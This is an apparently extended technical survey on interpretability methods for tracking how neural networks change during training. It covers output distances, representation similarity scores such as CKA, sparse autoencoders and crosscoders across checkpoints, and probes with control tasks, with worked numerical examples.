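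This is probably the most convincing use of trajectory PCA so far, but it is a finding about the models' behaviour. A model can make predictions close to those of ridge regression without computing them in the same way. Carroll and colleagues doubt whether their models match the ideal solutions on all inputs, and suggest looking inside the networks.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues make a broader claim in the title of their 2024 paper, *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*. A random walk would explain why one network's path looks low-dimensional, but not why many networks follow the same path, because independent walks move in unrelated directions. Networks whose outputs follow the same path could still use different mechanisms.

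### Distances between output distributions

Another way to compare two checkpoints' outputs is to measure how far apart their predictions are, without reducing them to a few components. This avoids a weakness of PCA on logits. Logits can change while the predictions stay the same, because adding the same number to every logit at one position changes none of the probabilities.

A simple measure is the total variation distance. For two checkpoints that assign probabilities p and q to the possible next tokens, it is

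½ · Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. Suppose that one checkpoint gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a later one gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first token is correct, the loss is the same, but the distance is 0.3.

We can date transitions by averaging this distance over many contexts for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and looking for peaks. A random walk with constant steps has no systematic peaks, so this method does not create the spurious turning points of PCA. But anything that changes the speed of training, such as a higher learning rate, can produce a peak without any new mechanism, and so can a longer interval between checkpoints.

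Small transitions can also be hard to see in the average, though perhaps less so than in the loss curve. The mechanism in the earlier example raises the probability of the correct token from 5% to 37% in 1% of contexts. The distance in those contexts is at least 0.32, which adds about 0.003 to the average. If the predictions in all other contexts change by 0.01 over the same interval, the average rises from 0.010 to about 0.013. This peak, about 30% above the background, should be visible if the background is steady.

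A model can also switch from one skill to another without changing speed, as in the example with two equal skills. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints then stays constant, so detecting the switch requires comparing directions. Comparing distances over short and long gaps can help. In straight-line distance between outputs, ten equal steps in the same direction take a model ten times as far as one step, while ten equal steps at right angles to each other take it only √10, or about 3.2, times as far. A dip in the ratio of long-gap to short-gap distance, measured with a window that slides along the run, would suggest that the model changed direction.

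## Do similarity scores between activations register a new mechanism?

Comparing outputs cannot reveal a change inside the network that leaves its predictions the same. To find such changes, researchers compare the activations of two checkpoints on the same inputs. Subtracting one set of activations from the other makes a feature that has only moved to another direction look new. Similarity scores avoid this problem by comparing how a layer arranges the inputs relative to each other at each checkpoint.

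### Centered kernel alignment

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers of neural networks. Let X be a matrix of one layer's activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for another checkpoint. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

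CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Equivalently, we can calculate CKA by making a table for each checkpoint. Each entry is the inner product of the activations for a pair of inputs, which measures how similarly the layer responds to them. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when we treat each as a long vector. It is 1 if the vectors are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

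CKA stays the same if we multiply all activations by the same number, rotate them or reorder the neurons, but it changes if we stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that is sensitive to this stretching because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that how much activations vary along a direction is meaningful.

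CKA ignores rotations, which makes sense when comparing networks that were trained separately, since their neurons don't correspond. It is riskier when comparing two checkpoints of one run. If a layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights don't rotate with them, the network stops working, but the CKA between the layer's old and new activations is still 1.

The score can also be too high when it is computed on too few inputs. For two layers of p neurons each with independent random activations, the true similarity is zero, but the formula gives about p/(n + p) on n inputs. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. An unbiased version of CKA corrects for this. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA in image models was stable on subsets of 10,000 images.

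### Canonical correlations and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two sets of activations and finds the direction in each along which they correlate best. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so noise in a direction with little variance counts as much as a major feature. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) tries to fix this by first discarding the smallest principal components, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) by giving more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations. Plain CCA also fails completely if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations, as CCA is, is then the same for all activations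 of full rank.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. If we first scale both sets so that their squared entries sum to 1, the squared distance is

d = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 to 2, so 1 − d/2 is a similarity between 0 and 1.

### What one new feature does to the scores

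Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and that training adds one more of the same size. With the variance set to 1, and leaving out a factor of n that cancels, ‖YᵀX‖² is 100, ‖XᵀX‖ is √100 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √101. CKA is therefore 100/(√100 · √101) = 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The same arithmetic gives the scores for other changes:

| Change to the layer | CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA correlation |
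|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal features, one more added | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 100 equal features, one replaced by a new one | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 equal features, one becomes ten times larger | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10 features of variance 10, joined by 90 of variance 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1 |

CCA gives a score of 1 when features are only added, because it averages over the directions in the smaller set, and all of those still have a perfect match. It is therefore a poor choice for finding a mechanism that adds to what a layer already represents.

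The layer where one feature grows has learned nothing new, yet CKA falls to 0.20. If the next layer divides the matching weights by ten, the output is exactly the same. In the last example, 90% of the features are new, but CKA falls only to 0.96. Both results occur because CKA weights directions by their variance in both sets of activations, so a few large directions dominate it. Procrustes distance has a weaker form of the same bias.

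These examples also assume that the new feature is active often. A feature that equals 1 on a fraction q of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 if it is active on half the inputs and about 0.01 if it is active on 1% of them. If a network has 100 features that are each active on half the inputs and gains one that is active on 1%, the CKA between its activations before and after the change is 0.99999.

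On inputs where the rare feature is active half the time, CKA would instead fall to 0.995, a drop about 600 times as large. For an induction head, repeated sequences of random tokens would be such inputs. But choosing them requires already suspecting an induction head, and then measuring prefix matching directly is usually simpler. Comparing a smaller part of the network also makes a new feature easier to detect, and it requires no hypothesis about the mechanism. If one attention head's output has ten equal features, adding an eleventh lowers its CKA to 1/√1.1, or about 0.95.

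A drop of 0.005 in CKA is noticeable only if the activations usually drift little between checkpoints. The inputs are the same at every checkpoint, so there is no sampling noise between them, but this drift also changes CKA. If CKA between neighbouring checkpoints is usually 0.999, a value of 0.995 is noticeable, but if it usually varies between 0.97 and 0.99, the new feature's effect can't be distinguished from the drift.

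### Reading a map of checkpoints

Researchers usually calculate the score for every pair of checkpoints and plot the scores as a square heatmap, with training time along both axes. The score is always 1 on the diagonal, where each checkpoint is compared with itself. A bright block along the diagonal is a period in which all checkpoints resemble each other, and the edge between two blocks marks a change in the activations.

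The following table compares a layer of 100 equal features that replaces 20 of them at once with a layer that replaces five in every interval:

| Checkpoints compared | CKA, sudden change | CKA, steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The sudden change produces a similarity map with two blocks of 1.00 and a value of 0.80 everywhere else. Steady drift produces a band that fades evenly away from the diagonal, with no block edges.

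*SVCCA* (2017) compared image classifiers' layers during training only with the layers of the finished network, which corresponds to one edge of the map. This can miss a mechanism that exists only temporarily. If a layer replaces 20 of its features with a second set and later replaces those with a third, its similarity to the final layer is 0.80 both before and after the first replacement. The full map shows both replacements.

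*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), the first study of this kind on language models, compared a language model with networks trained for other purposes. It found that the language model learned parts of speech before topics. During training, the model's recurrent layers became more similar to those of a network that tags parts of speech, while its embedding layers became less similar. Comparing a model with a network whose task is known gives evidence about what information the model contains, which comparing two checkpoints does not. However, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

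### Blocks in the training of image classifiers

The most detailed maps so far are in Sharon and Dar's *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024). They trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, continuing long after the networks had learned to label almost every training image correctly. The classifiers included both a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer. For each layer, they used 2,048 test images to compare about 1,100 checkpoints with one another, more than 600,000 pairs in all.

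Sharon and Dar divide training into three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorises atypical or mislabelled images, and finally keeps changing after it fits the training data. In ResNet-18, blocks on the similarity map matched these phases in the first layer and near the output, but not in every layer between. In the vision transformer, they matched in the last nine of its 12 blocks of layers, and the changes happened at about the same time in all nine. Sharon and Dar attribute this to the connections that carry activations past each layer.

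The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sharon and Dar used the CKA maps to mark the boundary between the first two phases by hand. They explain that no clear mathematical condition identified it in all experiments. The boundary lies near the point where the error on atypical images starts to fall fastest, but its agreement with the blocks is not an independent result. The boundary before the third phase is better because it is set without the maps, at the epoch when the training error falls below 0.1%.

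The plots also use a logarithmic time axis, which can make steady drift look like a block. If CKA fell by 0.02 for every 100 epochs between two checkpoints throughout training, all the checkpoints from epochs 1 to 100 would have a similarity of at least 0.98 with each other, and they would fill more than half of the axis. The edges of such a block would be blurred, so a sharp edge still suggests something other than steady drift.

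The sharpness of the edges depends on the optimizer as well as on what the network learns. The edges were clearer when Sharon and Dar trained with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. A blurred edge may therefore mean that the network acquired the same ability more gradually.

Sharon and Dar's results for ResNet-18's first layer show that a high similarity score can hide changes. CKA stayed close to 1 throughout training with Adam, which suggests that the layer changed little. They also trained a linear probe on the layer at each checkpoint and measured how often the probes from two checkpoints gave the same answer. This agreement varied over a wider range than CKA did, so the information relevant to the task had changed more than CKA suggested. The layer's CKA similarity to its random starting state also rose and stayed higher through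 the end of training, while the corresponding probe agreement rose only temporarily.

### Tests on networks with known differences

A good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, until each score showed a larger difference than it usually does between two BERT models trained from different starting weights. They also trained a probe to judge from the remaining components whether a film review was positive. Before any deletion, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

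| Measure | Components deleted before the score exceeds the baseline | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the information the probe relied on. PWCCA was the most sensitive to this loss, but it was also too sensitive to differences between training runs. It put the seventh layers of two separately trained models further apart than it put the seventh layer and any other layer of a single model. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance as the most consistent of the three measures.

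Their baseline is too strict for checkpoints from one run, which usually differ much less than separately trained networks. A researcher comparing neighbouring checkpoints might notice a deletion well before it reaches 97%. The ranking of the measures is more likely to hold for checkpoints, because CKA's bias towards large directions does not depend on the baseline.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for the opposite error, a low score without a meaningful change. In an image classifier's last hidden layer, they moved the activations for one class of images further from the others, without crossing the boundaries that a linear classifier uses to separate the classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the shift.

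Moving the activations of even one input far enough can sharply lower CKA, and Davari and colleagues derive the limit it approaches. For 10,000 inputs and activations that vary equally in 100 directions, moving one typical input very far away while the other 9,999 stay fixed lowers CKA toward √100/9,999, or about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues also trained a classifier to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look similar or all look different, and even draw a Christmas tree in the map of CKA scores, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for CKA, and they say that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. But in one manipulated network they examined, training had moved part of a single class away from the rest. Ordinary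 training could plausibly cause the same shift as a classifier becomes more confident about one class.

In a natural example cited by Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that a few dominant images caused the blocks in maps comparing the layers of large image models. Before interpreting an edge in a map of checkpoints, a researcher should therefore remove the inputs with the largest activations and recalculate the map.

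Switching to another score does not solve the problem in general. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures in six tests, and none was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs. The test most relevant to new mechanisms checks how well a measure separates groups of models that rely to different degrees on an artificial shortcut in their training data. On this test, where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet-18 but only 0.38 for BERT, despite ranking first for language models overall. The best measures for BERT, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, reached 0.64. All these comparisons used the last hidden layer of finished models, and nobody seems to have run an equally broad test on checkpoints from one training run.

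A more direct approach is to test whether one network can use the other's activations. In model stitching, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers, usually through a small trained layer, and measure how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA is harder to interpret than stitching results because its values have no intuitive meaning. With two checkpoints of one model, a researcher could also connect the layers directly, without the extra trained layer. If the combined network performs badly even though CKA is close to 1, the activations may have rotated between checkpoints, or an important direction with little variance may have changed.

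### When the activations settle before the skill does

A mechanism can also improve while the activations seem to stay the same. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The models were given an arbitrary number for each city, but never its coordinates. One task was to give the angle between three cities, which required a model to work out something equivalent to a map. A linear probe could eventually read the coordinates from the activations.

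Park plotted the activations for all cities at several points in training. On the distance, angle and compass-direction tasks, each model's arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed within the first 15% of training, but the loss kept falling and the answers kept improving long afterwards. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, the activations kept changing after accuracy had mostly levelled off. Activation changes and performance gains are therefore not reliable substitutes for each other.

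Park's finding is based on principal-component plots at six checkpoints, not on CKA, which the paper uses only to compare different models. The second checkpoint is 7.5% of the way through training, and the third, step 49,224 of 328,146, is at 15%. So the arrangement could have settled at any time between the two, or earlier if the small differences between the first plots don't matter.

At least two explanations for the later improvement fit the plots. The model may have learned to use its existing map better, through changes in attention or in the layers after the one Park plotted. Similarity scores for that layer cannot detect this, because its activations for the cities don't change. Alternatively, the map may have become more precise in directions with too little variance to see in the plots. CKA could miss this too, because it gives low-variance directions little weight.

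A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by saving more checkpoints and calculating CKA for every layer twice, once on the full activations and once after removing the largest principal components. If the second calculation showed the plotted layer still changing after the first showed it had settled, the map of the cities was still improving. If both showed the layer settling early, the researcher could next examine the attention heads and later layers that read from it.

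## Can individual features be followed from checkpoint to checkpoint?

A similarity score such as CKA describes a whole layer with one number, so a new feature barely changes the score if the layer already has many others. If each feature had its own curve over training, the new feature's curve would rise from zero to its full height no matter how many other features the layer had.

To list a layer's features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. For activations h, it computes

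z = s(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where s sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping z sparse. Nobody specifies the features beforehand. Researchers interpret them afterwards by reading the inputs that activate each one most.

### A separate dictionary at each checkpoint

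Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, in four layers of each model. Each SAE lists its features in arbitrary order, so the researchers had to match features across checkpoints. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they measured how strongly the features' activations correlate on 20,000 tokens and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Two paired features count as the same if their correlation is at least 0.5. An unmatched feature at the later checkpoint is a birth, and one at the earlier checkpoint is a death. The method excludes features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, so it would miss a rare mechanism.

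Two SAEs can learn different features even if the network hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. If we mistook them for SAEs trained on two different checkpoints, 70% of the features would seem to have disappeared and as many new ones to have appeared.

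Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Masking the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than masking stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were masked.

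The unstable features also lie in much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs may represent the same activations using different axes. Suppose one dictionary's three features point along the x, y and z axes, and another's point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The second set is also at right angles and spans the same space, but none of its directions has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the first, so all three features would fail to match.

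A researcher could therefore train several SAEs at each checkpoint and count only births of features that reappear across them. But unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so this filter might remove the kind of narrow new feature that CKA also misses.

False births can distort rates too. Stecher and colleagues report that features were born and died about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their first interval is 1,000 steps and their second is 9,000, so a constant number of false births per comparison would by itself make the rate appear to fall ninefold. But the number of births in Pythia-160M, weighted by the number of tokens on which the new features are active, also fell, from about 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second. The early burst is therefore probably real, though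 the size of the fall is uncertain.

An SAE's dictionary can also fail outright. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. The activations had changed, and by the end of training they varied in only about 13 effective dimensions. At that point, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. The SAE no longer described the layer, so the drop in active features did not mean that the model had lost hundreds of mechanisms. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the number of active features.

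### Features that move between layers

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) follow features across layers as well as checkpoints in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small 12-layer image classifier for 300 epochs and fitted SAEs with 960 features to each layer's summary vector for the image.

The researchers start from a feature found at one epoch and layer, and look for it at every other epoch and layer in two ways. They apply the original SAE to the activations there, which can fail if the feature has rotated. They also look for the best match in the SAE trained on those activations, which can fail if that SAE didn't learn the feature. For each method, they measure the rank correlation with the original feature's activations over the same images, and they keep the higher value.

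A feature counts as active at a checkpoint if this score exceeds a threshold in at least one layer. It has emerged once it is active at three consecutive checkpoints, and the first of the three is its emergence date. It has disappeared if it is inactive at five consecutive checkpoints and never becomes active again for a sustained period.

These rules stop a single noisy score from creating or ending a feature, but they also exclude short-lived features. Where the checkpoints are ten epochs apart, a feature that lasts less than 20 epochs can't qualify. The threshold is half the feature's highest score, excluding its starting point, so it varies between features. A feature whose best match is 0.9 needs a score above 0.45 to be active, while one whose best match is 0.2 needs only 0.1. Some features may therefore count as persisting even though their matches are very weak.

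To measure movement, Järve and colleagues average the positions of the layers where a feature is active, giving slightly more weight to higher scores. A feature migrates if this average shifts by more than one layer and the feature is not spread widely across layers. Migration towards deeper layers was rare, involving at most 4% of features from any starting point. Migration towards earlier layers was more common, mainly early in training, and the average shift reached about 2.5 layers. Features in deeper layers settled sooner.

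Some of this migration may be features spreading to more layers. If a feature is at first detectable only in layer 9 and later equally in layers 6 to 9, its average position moves from 9 to 7.5, so it counts as having migrated even though it never left layer 9. Whether a feature moves or spreads, someone watching only layer 6 would record a birth when it arrived there, even though the network had represented the same information for some time.

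Järve and colleagues also compared their method with CKA. They calculated the CKA similarity of layer 8 at epoch 1 to every layer over 120 epochs, then mapped individual features from the same starting point. The CKA map showed one general trend, while the features followed different paths. This illustrates how an average can hide differences between features, but the researchers selected the features for their variety and did not count how many transitions each method found. They also trained only one network per dataset, did not test whether the network uses the features, and say that stronger claims would need several seeds.

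### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by using one dictionary for several checkpoints. It combines the activations of all checkpoints on a given input into one shared set of feature activations f, then reconstructs each checkpoint t separately:

ĥₜ = Wₜf + bₜ

Feature i therefore keeps the same index throughout, but has its own direction at each checkpoint t, given by column i of Wₜ. The length of that column, called the decoder norm, measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Training penalises the feature's activation times its norm, so the norm should shrink towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful.

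In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features. To test whether a feature's norm reflects its strength, they trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when the feature is active. The probes' errors fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

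Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions before and after that step were nearly at right angles, so matching features by direction would have failed just as most of them were forming. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which activate when a repeated pattern is about to continue, and features for particular contexts mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, which needs a previous-token head first.

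The general pattern recurred in two Pythia-160M models with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model. Using only 16 checkpoints gave nearly the same trends but less precise dates. These checks support the timing of changes in the feature population as a whole, but they don't confirm the identity of any individual feature.

*Crosscoding Through Time* compares only two or three checkpoints at once, in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, using 16,384 features from a middle layer. Instead of relying on norms, it estimates how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice between correct and incorrect verb forms. A feature's relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the absolute size of this effect divided by the sum over all the checkpoints compared. Some examples from Pythia-1B are:

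| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model seems to move from particular words and endings towards broader grammatical classes, and new features gain importance even after accuracy levels off. In BLOOM, several language-specific features gave way to features shared between languages. The dates are rough because there are so few checkpoints. For example, the feature for people became important somewhere between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

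Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. If a feature harms the correct answer at the first checkpoint and helps it by the same amount at the second, it gets 0.5 at both, just like a feature whose effect didn't change.

### Births created by the dictionary

Crosscoders can make a shared feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. In one comparison involving a reasoning model, 98.3% of the features that a standard crosscoder labelled as specific to one model were false positives.

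The penalty on norms is one reason a feature can seem to appear later than it did. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and true strength a at some checkpoint. If the crosscoder gives it norm d, the reconstruction error is (a − d)² and the penalty is λd. Their sum is smallest at d = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a feature whose strength is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at four successive checkpoints gets norms of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. It seems to appear at the fourth checkpoint, although it was present from the first.

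*Crosscoding Through Time* uses this kind of penalty. Its estimated effects don't solve the problem because they pass through the same decoder, so a feature with a norm of zero automatically has an estimated effect of zero. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong features, which shrinks them less but still suppresses weak ones. A feature that grows steadily may then seem to appear more abruptly than it did.

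A crosscoder could also merge unrelated features or split a single feature. Ge and colleagues argue that merging would make the reconstruction worse, because the features are active on different inputs. They also argue that merged features would be hard to interpret, and they did not find such features. They did find rare cases of splitting. Three features in Pythia-160M all responded to long repeated passages, but each existed only during a different part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature of this kind was active at each checkpoint, and larger dictionaries split it into more pieces.

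An induction feature that appears late may therefore mark a refinement of something the model could already do. Step 2,000 is about 4 billion tokens into training, within the window when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models. Before accepting that a feature is new, a researcher should check whether one with a similar direction and similar examples disappeared at about the same time.

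### A feature is not yet a mechanism

Finding a feature shows that information is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on subject–verb agreement, induction and a task that requires picking the right name in a sentence. Removing the top few dozen disrupted performance on all three. Keeping only the top features preserved performance on agreement and induction but not on the naming task, so the top features left out some that the naming task needs. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk", and different features dominated at different points in training.

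*Crosscoding Through Time* checked its estimates by removing the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The estimates had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the measured relative effects at two checkpoints, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for decoder norms. But the dictionary misses part of the computation. In the three-way comparison for Pythia-1B, replacing activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 nats at the first checkpoint and 0.54 at the last.

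Stecher and colleagues also tested how much long-lived features matter by removing them. Removing all 51 from every layer they studied in Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 comparable but shorter-lived features raised it by 0.57 nats, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the increase from removing long-lived features came from 19 that were hard to interpret, many of them active on fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, made almost no difference. A long-lived feature with a convincing label may therefore contribute little on its own.

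A feature's measured effect can grow even if the feature itself doesn't change, because later parts of the network may have learned to use it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into logits. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are". Applying the finished model's unembedding matrix to the same activations gives "are" the higher logit.

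He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the matrix itself at 32 checkpoints, which requires the weights but no text. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly steps 570 to 1,600. This period overlaps with when most of Ge and colleagues' features began to form, so a feature's growing effect on the output at that time may partly reflect a change in the matrix. For the final activations, swapping matrices between checkpoints can separate changes in the feature from changes in the matrix. For a feature in a middle layer, a researcher would also have to account for changes in every later layer.

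## What do probes tracked across training show, and what do they miss?

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a noun is plural, and trains the probe to predict it from the activations. Repeating this at every checkpoint gives a curve of how well the probe predicts that property over training, with no need to match features between dictionaries as with sparse autoencoders. But probes only cover properties that someone thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can find features before anyone knows what they mean.

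A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score,

wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the vector of activations, and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own values wₖ and bₖ, using labelled examples, while the network stays fixed. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on other examples. To track the property over training, the researcher also has to decide whether to retrain the probe at each checkpoint, which layer to read, and what score to count as no better than nothing.

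### Why a fixed probe can fail

Suppose a layer represents grammatical number along one direction. Plural nouns are centred on +1 along it and singular nouns on −1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. A probe that classifies nouns by their sign along this direction is right 97.7% of the time. Now suppose training rotates the direction, and the next layer's weights rotate with it, so the network's outputs don't change.

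| Rotation since the probe was trained | Accuracy of the fixed probe | Accuracy of a retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 180° | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Ge and colleagues found that most features in their Pythia models rotated by nearly 90° around step 1,000. A fixed probe can also fail without any rotation. If all the activations in the example shift by +2 along the direction, the probe classifies nearly every noun as plural and its accuracy drops to about 51%.

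Most studies therefore retrain the probe at each checkpoint. A fixed probe is still useful for comparison. If the retrained probe does well and the fixed one does badly, the information has moved or changed form. If both do well, the network has kept the same direction.

A direction computed halfway through training can still work after the rest of training and fine-tuning. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2024) probed all 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model Amber at 360 checkpoints for properties such as whether a statement is true. The probes' accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. The paper also computed the difference between the model's average activations on positive and negative examples at a checkpoint halfway through training. Adding this vector to the activations of AmberChat, a version of the finished model fine-tuned for conversation,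 raised its score for truthful and informative answers from 37% to 68%. A vector computed the same way from AmberChat itself raised the score to 66%.

### What the probe can learn by itself

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. Suppose a probe has to label each word's part of speech. If the activations identify the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "the" a determiner, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

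Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

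Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real labels but could memorise far more. With its hidden layer cut to 10 units, it was still 97.2% accurate on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

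Ranking layers by accuracy alone can also give the wrong order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

If a probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 94% between two checkpoints while its control accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its selectivity (accuracy minus control accuracy) falls from 30 points to 24. The network may only have made words easier to identify. Plotting control accuracy over training would reveal this and needs no extra labels.

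*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so an ideal probe for that task only has to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher when the probe is hard to learn as well as when it makes errors, and unlike selectivity, it does not depend on careful tuning of the probe. It could also be useful late in training, because it can keep falling after accuracy stops improving.

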